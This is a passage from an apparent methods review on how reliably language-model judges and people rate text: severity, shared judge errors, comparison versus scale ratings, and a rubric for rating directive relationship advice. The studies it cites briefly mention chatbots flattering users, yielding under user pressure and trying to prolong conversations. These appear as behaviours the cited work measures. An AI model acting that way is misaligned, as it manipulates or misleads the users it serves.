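In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used the model to compare nine language models with human raters of hate speech. Thousands of people had already rated the social media comments on ten questions, from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for mass killing. In this study, a severe rater is slow to call something hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person, ranging from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers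 were therefore about three times GPT-5.4's.

Yet a scale built only from the models' ratings put 5,990 comments in nearly the same order as a scale built from people's (a rank correlation of 0.92). That is what a difference in severity should look like. The results for single questions, from 70 comments that more than 200 people each had rated, are less tidy:

| Question | People with each other (alpha) | Models with each other (alpha) | One model with the median person (average kappa) |
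|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful or not | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positive or negative | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Insulting | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Attacking or defending | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Calls for violence | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Hate speech overall | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Calls for mass killing | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Humiliating | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Dehumanizing | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
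| Treats the group as inferior | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

On the overall hate speech question, the models agreed very well with each other but matched the median person worse than on any other question. All nine were more likely to label a comment hate speech than their other answers predicted. They were generally less likely than predicted to answer yes on dehumanization, violence and mass killing. For example, one comment told an immigrant, with profanity, to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanizing, but only two of the nine models did. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models interpret the extreme questions more literally and apply the general label more loosely.

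A single correction for severity would therefore improve the scores on some questions and make others worse. A judge of chatbot advice might likewise have a low threshold for calling a reply "directive" but a high one for saying that it gives an order, and a rubric with only one of those questions would reveal only one of those thresholds.

A model judge's severity also depends on the prompt. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by almost half. Asking the questions one at a time changed MiniMax M2.5's severity from −0.40 to −1.03. A developer who corrects for a judge's severity would have to estimate it again after changing the prompt.

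Model judges can also be too lenient. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and had four models reply. A good reply would acknowledge that something was missing, hedge, or ask a question, while a bad one would answer as confidently as if the message were complete. That confidence is close to implied authority because it suggests more knowledge than anyone could have. The same four models judged the replies, and two independent clinicians labelled a sample of 50.

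| Judge | Replies passed | Gap from the stricter clinician (52%) | Gap from the more lenient clinician (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | +32 points | +14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | +28 points | +10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | +20 points | +2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | +14 points | −4 points |

All four model judges passed more replies than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 clearly passed more than the more lenient one. The clinicians were 18 points apart, so how lenient a judge looks depends heavily on which clinicians the researcher recruited.

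GPT-5.5 was more lenient than the stricter clinician, passing 17 replies that the clinician failed and failing only one that the clinician passed. Severity may not be the only difference between them, because the clinician's pass rate varied more than the judges' with where the deletion cut off the message. The clinician passed 42% of replies to messages that broke off mid-word and 83% of replies to messages that ended at a natural point, while the judges' average rose only from 74% to 79%. Perhaps a mid-word break made the missing information obvious to the clinician, while the judges gave it little weight. This is weak evidence at most, since only 12 of the 50 replies answered messages that ended at a natural point, and the other clinician's pass rate also hardly changed. If the explanation is right, the stricter clinician and the judges were responding to different features, and their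 agreement would change with the mix of messages.

A high correlation can hide a problem like this. In *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026), a model judge and two people scored 50 replies to dangerous requests on four criteria. Across all four together, the judge's scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.90 with each person's. But two of the criteria were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply refused. On how well the reply used psychological techniques, rated from 1 to 5, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.68, and the judge averaged 0.56 points above one person and 0.94 above the other. The gap with the first person varied with the score. When that person gave a 1 or a 5, the judge was typically about a quarter of a point away, but for scores in between it was 1.26 points away. Subtracting 0.56 from all the judge's scores would therefore worsen its agreement on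 the 1s and 5s, where it was already close.

### Whether agreeing with advice makes it sound milder

The closest evidence on whether a rater's own opinion colours the score comes from research on how models read words like "probably".

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave people and ten models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her flight will land around 6pm" and asked how probable the speaker thought the event was, from 0 to 100. Nobody could know whether Maria was right, so the answers should depend only on the word "likely". The researchers then used statements that were plainly true or false, such as trivia about capital cities, but the right answer still depended only on what the speaker believed.

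The models' own knowledge affected how they interpreted uncertainty words. For the same word, the six best models gave answers averaging 7.0 points lower when the statement was false than when it was true. The gap was much smaller in people. The researchers also scored each answer by the share of people who had given the same number in the first task. Moving to the true and false statements lowered this score by 0.9 points for people and 4.3 for models. On 400 further statements from school science questions, nine of the ten models again showed a gap, of about 6 to 17 points.

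These models are now old. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 probability words without any statement attached. On average, the models put the words in the same order as people but read most of them as somewhat more probable. "Possible" averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people, and the models disagreed about it most. Because the words were tested alone, the study can't show whether newer models still mix in their own opinions. In the older models, beliefs had a 49.5-point effect on the reading of "possible", which suggests that belief matters most when the wording is least precise. In advice, "could" and "might" are similarly open to interpretation.

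The event being described also affects how people read probability words. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews experiments in which they took the same word to mean a higher chance when the event was common or its consequences were severe. A human rater might therefore read "He might hurt you" as a firmer claim than "He might be late", although both use "might".

None of this research measured directiveness, and the effect of a rater's beliefs could differ between scales. If a rater believes the partner is dangerous, "He is dangerous" may sound more certain and so score higher on implied authority. The same belief could make "Leave this week" score lower on pressure, because the deadline seems justified. Averaging the two scales might then hide the effect.

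### Mistakes that judges share

Researchers often use several judges, hoping that their mistakes will cancel out. This works only to the extent that the mistakes differ. If every judge scores pressure one point too low, their average will also be one point too low, however many judges there are.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and a judge counted as wrong when it differed from their majority. On average, two judges' errors correlated at 0.39. A formula from survey sampling converts this into the number of independent judges that would be worth as much:

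n(effective) = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

The nine judges had an average correlation φ of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / 4.13). Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%, while nine independent judges with the same individual error rates should have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected if they were independent.

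Choosing judges from different companies helped very little, because their errors were nearly as similar as those of judges from the same company. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly improved the vote, because weighting can't produce an answer that none of them gave.

Ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three such datasets, which makes people look about twice as independent as the model judges. This comparison somewhat overstates people's independence, because the human majority defines the right answer, so any mistake that most people share counts as correct. Some sentence pairs may also have no right answer. But the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity can't be the main cause of their lack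 of independence. Similar training is a plausible explanation, but the correlations alone don't prove it. In Contreras's study, the length, formatting and enthusiasm of the replies didn't explain what the judges had in common.

Pooling didn't help in the medical study either. All four judges passed 31 of the 50 replies, and the stricter clinician failed eight of those. Passing a reply when at least two judges passed it gave a kappa of 0.30 with that clinician, compared with 0.55 for Grok alone and 0.56 when all four had to pass it. With only 50 replies, these differences could be due to chance, but a unanimous rule should help if the judges are too lenient, because it makes the panel stricter. It doesn't make their errors more independent, and it would worsen agreement if the judges were already too strict.

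### Changing one feature at a time

To find out which features raters respond to, a researcher can write versions of a text that differ in only one respect, known as minimal pairs, and have people and models rate them all. The relationship advice gives a simple set:

| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| "You could leave him." | Starting point |
| "You need to leave him." | Modal verb |
| "Any therapist would tell you that you could leave him." | Authority cue |
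| "You could leave him this week." | Deadline |
| "You could stay with him." | The advice itself |

If a judge differs from people only in severity, each change in wording will shift its scores and theirs in the same way, and its scores will be consistently higher or lower. If beliefs matter, the gap between two raters will change when "leave" becomes "stay", and the direction of that change will depend on what each rater would have advised. The researcher has to ask raters what they would have advised, because leaving is a bigger step than staying and advice to leave may sound more directive to everyone. If judges share an error, changing "could" to "need to", for example, will affect all their scores differently from people's. The models might also all share an opinion about leaving, in which case the belief effect would be a shared error.

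A deadline should mainly raise scores for pressure, and the therapist should mainly raise scores for implied authority. If "need to" raises people's scores only for directiveness but raises a judge's scores for all three qualities, the judge isn't separating them.

The sizes of the changes should be compared with care, because scores near the end of a scale have little room to move. Suppose 20% of people call the "could" version directive and 50% call the "need to" version directive. A judge that responds to the modal exactly as people do, but whose severity is lower by 2 log-odds units, would call the two versions directive 65% and 88% of the time. Its rate rises by 23 percentage points, compared with 30 for people, though both increases are the same in log-odds.

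In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) ran the modal part of this test. They used sentences with and without "must", such as "I must play with the boy's cars" and "I play with the boy's cars." A hundred people and GPT-4o rated how strongly each sentence implied an obligation. People answered from 1 to 5, but the published results give the scale as 0 to 5 and include GPT-4o scores below 1. The table therefore also shows each change as a share of the scale, assuming 1 to 5 for people and 0 to 5 for GPT-4o.

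| Sentences | Rater | Without "must" | With "must" | Change as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a role, such as a waitress's job | People | 3.11 | 4.17 | 27% |
| About a role, such as a waitress's job | GPT-4o | 0.30 | 4.95 | 93% |
| Everyday actions | People | 1.90 | 3.33 | 36% |
| Everyday actions | GPT-4o | 0.10 | 4.90 | 96% |

Severity can't explain this, because GPT-4o gave lower scores than people did when "must" was absent and higher scores when it was present. People gave a waitress's duties a middling score even without "must", presumably because they know what the job involves, while GPT-4o's score depended almost entirely on the word. Other models erred in the same direction. In a yes-or-no test, six models from four companies classified at most 4% of everyday sentences without a modal of obligation as "deontic", and between 54% and 98% of those with one.

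Part of the difference may come from the question asked. A linguist could reasonably call "I must play with the boy's cars" deontic, while the people had to say whether the context implied an obligation. When the researchers asked instead whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without a modal. The sentences also concern the speaker's own duties and don't tell the reader to do anything. Each person saw both versions of every sentence, which may have drawn attention to "must" and inflated the human effect. These models are well behind current ones, so the result is a reason to test today's judges on "You need to leave him" but doesn't reliably predict how they would score it.

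*The Deontic Gap* (2026) found that AI-generated text used the modals "must" and "need to" more often than human writing did, but "should" and "have to" less often. A judge that overreacted to "must" could therefore make chatbots look bossier than people, and overreacting to "should" could have the opposite effect.

The nearest evidence on authority cues is a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied political persuasion). According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the study found that fake references sway both human and model judges. This suggests that both groups respond to the cue, but they were judging the quality of answers, not how much authority the answers claimed.

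Outside English, *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) comes closest in design. It used 145 pairs of Japanese emails that asked for a recommendation letter, asked for more time or declined a request. In each pair, a learner of Japanese wrote one email and a native writer rewrote it. Each person read only one email and so could not compare the two versions, while six models rated all 290. But the raters gave their impressions of the writer, and a rewritten email can differ from the original in grammar, politeness and directness at once, so a difference between how people and models reacted to a pair could not be traced to any one of these. Japanese can express a request at many levels of politeness, so a version of the study that changed only the verb ending would be a good test of whether a judge's reading of English modals carries over to another language.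 None of these experiments varied a deadline in any language, so they do not test the effect of pressure even indirectly.

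## Which rating designs raise agreement

Several common changes to a rating design raise agreement partly by removing hard cases or fine distinctions. In the extreme case, a researcher could reach perfect agreement by discarding every reply that raters disagree about. Other changes make it easier for raters to judge the same quality. Both kinds can produce the same rise in kappa, so it helps to check whether the new ratings still separate the replies that the researcher wants to tell apart.

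### Comparing replies instead of scoring them

People often give the same item a different score when they rate it again on a scale. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowd workers rate how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were, on a nine-point scale with example words for both ends and the middle. When workers rated the same term again, minutes or days later, they gave a different answer 37% of the time.

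The alternative they tested, best–worst scaling, shows a rater four items and asks which has the most of a quality and which has the least. If a rater picks reply A as the most directive of four and reply D as the least, those two answers settle five of the six possible comparisons and leave open only B against C. Each item appears in several sets of four, and its score is

score = (times chosen as most − times chosen as least) / times shown

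A reply that raters saw eight times, and chose as the most directive five times and the least directive once, would score 0.5.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best–worst scaling with a rating scale for measuring sentiment. They collected the same number of annotations with each method, split them randomly in half, and compared how the two halves ranked the terms. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. The difference was larger for phrases with modal verbs such as "might" and "should" (0.96 against 0.80), and larger still for positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong" (0.79 against 0.17). Modals and negations also cause much of the difficulty in rating directiveness.

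Best–worst scaling has less of an advantage for long texts because raters must read four items for each annotation. This hardly matters for two-word phrases, but for chatbot replies it means four times as much reading as a scale rating. If raters spent that time on four times as many scale ratings, the 0.80 for modal phrases should rise to about 0.94, nearly as high as with best–worst scaling. The 0.17 for negated phrases would rise only to about 0.45, so best–worst scaling would keep some of its advantage there.

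Kappa isn't a good check on this method. *Word Affect Intensities* (2017) explains that raters should disagree when two items in a set are nearly equal, because that disagreement gives the items similar scores.

Comparison improves measurement mainly by removing differences in severity, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still agree on which of two replies is pushier. Comparison seems to help models as well as people. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a study of essay marking in which both were more reliable at comparing essays than at judging them against a fixed standard. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites an extreme case in which Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, had a weighted kappa of 0.021 when it scored essays singly and 0.633 when it compared them in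 pairs.

Comparisons show which of two replies is more directive, but not how directive either one is. Even if every reply in a batch is gentle, one will still rank as the most directive. Scores from different batches also can't be compared unless raters compare some replies across the batches.

### Agreement on 87 attributes

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used comparisons on a much larger scale, giving 21 language models 50,013 pairs of replies from 17 public collections. Each model chose the better reply in every pair and judged which reply had more of each of 87 attributes, from humour to factual accuracy. The researchers asked about each attribute separately, and asked twice, swapping the order of the replies. They counted an answer as definite only if the model picked the same reply both times.

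The main analysis excludes two small models that chose whichever reply came second about 80% of the time. When two of the other 19 judges preferred the same reply, they agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons where both gave a definite answer. When they preferred different replies, they still agreed on 85.9%, or 83.6% with all 21 judges included. For example, the judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home workout plans they preferred, but all 19 found the same plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a definite answer found the other plan more insightful.

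Forcefulness is the attribute closest to directiveness and pressure. Assertiveness, which Cao and colleagues group with confidence and hedging, is closer to implied authority. "Directness" is less relevant than it sounds, because they group it with focus and relevance, so it probably means getting to the point. The table covers the 19 judges.

| Attribute | Agreement, all pairs of replies | Agreement when judges preferred different replies | Comparisons where both judges were definite |
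|---|---|---|---|
| Directness | 85.0% | 83.7% | 34.5% |
| Assertiveness | 88.8% | 87.7% | 33.1% |
| Forcefulness | 77.4% | 76.5% | 30.1% |
| Hedging | 92.5% | 92.7% | 22.6% |
| Verbosity | 96.5% | 96.2% | 55.8% |

When both judges gave a definite answer about forcefulness, they agreed 77.4% of the time, the third-lowest rate among the 87 attributes. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.55. In 70% of comparisons, at least one judge had no definite answer, so the two judges gave the same definite answer in only about 23% of all comparisons.

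The headline result also depends on how undecided comparisons are handled. When Cao and colleagues used a single reading of each pair instead of two consistent ones, agreement on attributes was 76.5%, no better than the 76.7% on which reply was preferable. When they treated "no definite answer" as a third possible answer, agreement was lower on attributes than on preferences (a kappa of 0.425 against 0.491). So when two judges both found a clear difference, they usually agreed on which reply had more of a quality, but they often disagreed about whether there was a clear difference. Van Nuenen's two coders had the same disagreement over their pairs of advice. In *MindTailor* (2026), which compared replies offering emotional support, dropping ties raised agreement between pairs of model judges from 0.66–0.76 to 0.82–0.91.

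Seven human raters showed a similar pattern on 21 pairs that the models had disagreed about. They agreed on the better reply in 57.6% of comparisons and on attributes in 92.8%. But the researchers had picked pairs whose differences were easy to inspect, and asked about only two or three attributes for each. On two undisputed pairs, the raters agreed more on the better reply (100%) than on attributes (84.7%).

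*JudgeProfile* makes a stronger case for asking about each quality separately. When two judges gave definite answers on at least 20 of the same attributes without conflicting, they still preferred different replies 14.5% of the time. Cao and colleagues estimated how much weight each judge gave each attribute, and the weights correlated at only 0.61 between judges. Replacing these with weights learned from reference labels, many of them human preferences, raised the judges' average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%.

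When raters give a single pushiness score, they can disagree because each decides how much an order counts relative to a deadline. Asking about orders and deadlines separately and combining the answers with published weights removes that source of disagreement. However, fixed weights don't account for combinations, such as a deadline that matters only because it comes with an order.

### Yes-or-no questions and merged labels

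Another option is to replace a broad scale with narrow yes-or-no questions. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for chatbot behaviour that might encourage unhealthy attachment. Its nine questions include whether a reply flatters the user, claims human feelings or tries to prolong the conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, and six people also labelled 90 replies, with two people per reply.

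Kappa was 0.76 between two people and 0.71 between the judge and a person. The figures are comparable because both describe pairs of individual raters. In a second study with 180 new replies, the figures were 0.73 and 0.65, and they varied a good deal by question.

| Check | Two people, kappa | Judge and a person, kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Invents personal details, such as a home or hobbies | 0.90 | 0.95 |
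| Expresses emotions of its own | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Tries to prolong the conversation | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Flatters the user | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Defers to the user even when the user is wrong | 0.57 | 0.42 |

The human figures come from only 20 replies per check, so small differences mean little. Still, flattery is harder to judge than an invented hobby, which a rater can point to, because the rater has to decide how much praise the user deserved. Asking a yes-or-no question doesn't make that decision easier. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports a similar gap. Model judges matched the experts' majority 78% to 84% of the time on whether an answer addressed the requirements, but 50% to 66% of the time on whether its execution was clear.

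Raters can also set different thresholds for answering yes. On the same replies, GPT-5.4 found attempts to prolong the conversation in 79.3% and Claude in 49.3%. Yet three judges from different companies ranked the tested chatbots almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.96. A developer could therefore use such checks to find the bossiest of several chatbots, but the exact share of bossy replies would be less reliable. Claude's relatively good agreement with people may be partly due to the rubric's wording, which Huang and colleagues revised until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading of the rubric.

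Yes-or-no answers also discard strength. "I'd probably leave him" and "Leave him tonight" would both count as directive.

Merging neighbouring labels has the same drawback and can hide a weakness in the judge. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) tested whether chatbots abandon their positions when a user attacks them with philosophical arguments. A judge and human annotators labelled each reply as holding its position, giving in partly or giving in fully. Merging the last two labels raised kappa between the judge and a person from 0.380 to 0.514 but barely changed kappa between two people, which went from 0.393 to 0.395.

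The judge and the person disagreed on 58 of 152 replies with three labels, but on only 34 when two of the labels were merged. The other 24 disagreements were about whether the chatbot had given in partly or fully. The two people disagreed about this on only one of 30 replies. The judge seems to have been worse than people at this distinction, and merging the labels hid the problem.

Fewer labels also make agreement by chance more likely. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a study of model-written research reports, moving from three grades to two raised judge–human agreement by about 20 percentage points on an F1 measure. If the grades were equally common, random guessing would gain about 17 points from the same change. When both scores are rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, agreement rises by less, from about 0.32 to 0.46.

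Merging categories is reasonable when nobody will use the distinction between them. Researchers can merge recommendations with orders if they are measuring how often chatbots give any advice, but they need to keep the two separate if they are measuring bossiness.

### Training, worked examples and longer rubrics

The evidence that training helps people agree is mostly indirect. Chi and colleagues' counsellors agreed far more than lay raters did, but they had professional experience as well as training. In the furniture study, coders agreed more after training, but the researchers had also changed what counted as a directive. The workers who contradicted themselves on 37% of repeated terms had seen worked examples and passed regular checks, so brief preparation doesn't make ratings on a nine-point scale consistent.

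For model judges, the evidence is better for anchors, which are texts that people have already scored. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that two models whose essay scores correlated equally well with human scores could still differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Adjusting a model's scores with 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that such an adjustment could remove. Averaging repeated scores from the same model made them steadier but no more accurate.

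Anchors also help catch changes in the judge. One model update shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale, and rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the study's five shifts. Anchors improve measurement by tying scores to a human standard, but that standard comes only from the people who scored the anchors. If those people all find "You should leave him" mild, the adjusted judge will score it as mild for everyone.

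Asking about one quality at a time also helps. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on one question can change with the other questions in the same prompt. In the essay study, scoring each quality in a separate call halved the halo effect, in which a general impression of the essay influences every score. A poor general impression of a reply could similarly raise its scores for directiveness, authority and pressure. Separate calls cost more money but don't make the ratings less nuanced.

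More detailed rubrics have not consistently improved model judges' agreement with people. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues) compared prompts with different amounts of detail on eight collections of rated texts. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human ratings was 0.468 when the prompt only named the quality and 0.469 when it also defined the quality and described each score. The smaller Llama 3 8B improved from 0.294 to 0.352, while Phi-3 Medium fell from 0.367 to 0.334. These are old models, and many of the qualities were familiar, such as fluency and coherence. A definition may matter more for implied authority, because a judge given only the name might take it to mean citing experts.

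Newer evidence also favours keeping rating designs simple. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made model judges agree more with one another but not with people. It also cites a 2026 study in which representative examples, added context and separate model calls tended to improve agreement with people, while complexity reduced it. In *JudgeProfile*, a rubric with six criteria improved four judges' match with the reference labels by 1.2 to 3.0 points. Combining their separate answers on the same criteria with learned weights improved it by 2.5 to 4.8 points.

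### Sending disputed replies to people

When two model judges agree on nearly every text, people can concentrate on the few that the judges label differently. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study how often chatbots yield to a user who keeps pushing an answer or a choice. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol labelled almost 104,000 replies and agreed on 95.7% to 98.4% of them, depending on the chatbot. People would therefore have to read only about 1,700 to 4,500 replies to settle every disagreement.

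Three people labelled a sample of 180 replies without seeing the judges' labels. On the 120 replies where the judges agreed, the human majority gave the same answer 118 times. The three people also agreed less on the 60 replies where the judges split, with a kappa of 0.46 compared with 0.79 on the whole sample. On those 60, the human majority matched Claude's label 29 times and GPT's 27 times.

Judges' disagreements help identify ambiguous replies, but a human vote doesn't make those replies clear. Recording only the majority's label would make a disputed reply look as certain as any other. Keeping all three labels, or marking the reply as disputed, preserves the disagreement. Yang and colleagues left disputed replies out of their main analysis, which could have distorted the results, but including them at the human majority's rate changed no task family's rate of yielding by more than 2.1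 percentage points.

This design also misses errors that the judges share. Both replies on which the judges agreed but people overruled them contained "it is your call, go ahead", which can be permission or a recommendation. The judges' one systematic disagreement was over a similar question, when supporting a personal choice becomes endorsing it. Such cases were rare among the study's puzzles and factual questions but would be common in a study of advice. People should therefore also label a random sample of the replies on which judges agree.

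### A rubric for the two replies

These results suggest that asking raters a few short questions separately, with examples, raises agreement. The rubric below uses this format for the two replies about leaving a partner.

| Question | Answers | "You need to leave him this week. Any therapist would tell you the same." | "You could think about whether leaving is right for you." | Likely disagreement |
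|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Directiveness:** how strongly does the reply tell the user to take the main action? | 0: doesn't raise it; 1: raises it without favouring it; 2: favours it but leaves room to refuse; 3: leaves no room to refuse | 3 | 1 | First reply: 2 or 3 |
| **Authority to know:** does the reply imply that it, or a source it speaks for, knows better than the user? | Yes or no | Yes | No | Whether "any therapist" counts |
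| **Authority to decide:** does the reply treat the decision as someone else's to make? | Yes or no | Unclear | No | First reply |
| **Pressure, time:** does the reply set a deadline or urge haste? | Yes or no, with the words | Yes: "this week" | No | Little |
| **Pressure, cost:** does the reply use guilt or threaten a loss? | Yes or no, with the words | No | No | Little |

The "main action" here is leaving. Without the rule to score the main action, some raters would score the second reply as an instruction to think. Raters should also see the whole conversation, since earlier arguments for leaving could raise the second reply's score to a 2. The first reply could get a 2 or a 3 because raters can read "need to" as advice or as an order.

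A strict rater could object that "any therapist" claims no standing for the chatbot itself. Researchers can settle this by counting any source that the reply speaks for, though this slightly broadens the concept. Raters will probably have the most trouble with the question about who decides, as Contreras's raters did with deference. It would help to give them examples, such as "You're not going back there" for a yes and "I'd leave him, but it's your decision" for a no. The first reply falls between these, so researchers should expect raters to disagree about it and should report the disagreement.

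"This week" counts as a deadline even if the user has said that she is afraid of her partner and he is due home on Saturday. Whether the danger justifies the deadline is a separate question, and only she can say how hard the deadline made it for her to wait. The yes-or-no format also treats "this week" and "within the hour" alike, so a study of urgency would need to rate deadlines on a scale. Before using the rubric, researchers could test it on pairs of texts that differ only in whether they include a deadline, to check that adding one changes only the answer about time.

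### How many raters an average needs

If individual ratings are unreliable, a researcher can average more of them. The Spearman–Brown formula, which restates the ICC for averaged ratings, gives the reliability R of the mean of k ratings from the reliability r of one:

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Solving for the number of raters gives

k = R·(1 − r) / (r·(1 − R))

In Contreras's study, the reliability (r) of a single rater's guardedness scores was about 0.20. At r = 0.20, getting an average rating with a reliability of 0.80 takes (0.80 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.20) = 16 raters per reply.

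| Reliability of one rater | Raters needed for 0.70 | Raters needed for 0.80 | Raters needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 27 | 46 | 104 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The top row roughly matches how reliably people rated deference. If a clearer question raised single-rater reliability from 0.20 to 0.40, each reply would need ten fewer raters, provided the question still measured the same quality.

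The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. Sixteen calls to one model judge don't meet that condition, and neither do sixteen different models if their errors overlap as much as those in Kohli's panel.

Averaging also treats every difference between raters as error. That is reasonable when they count deadlines. But when they report how much pressure they felt, the average hides how readers differ, and adding raters makes it more precise without revealing those differences.
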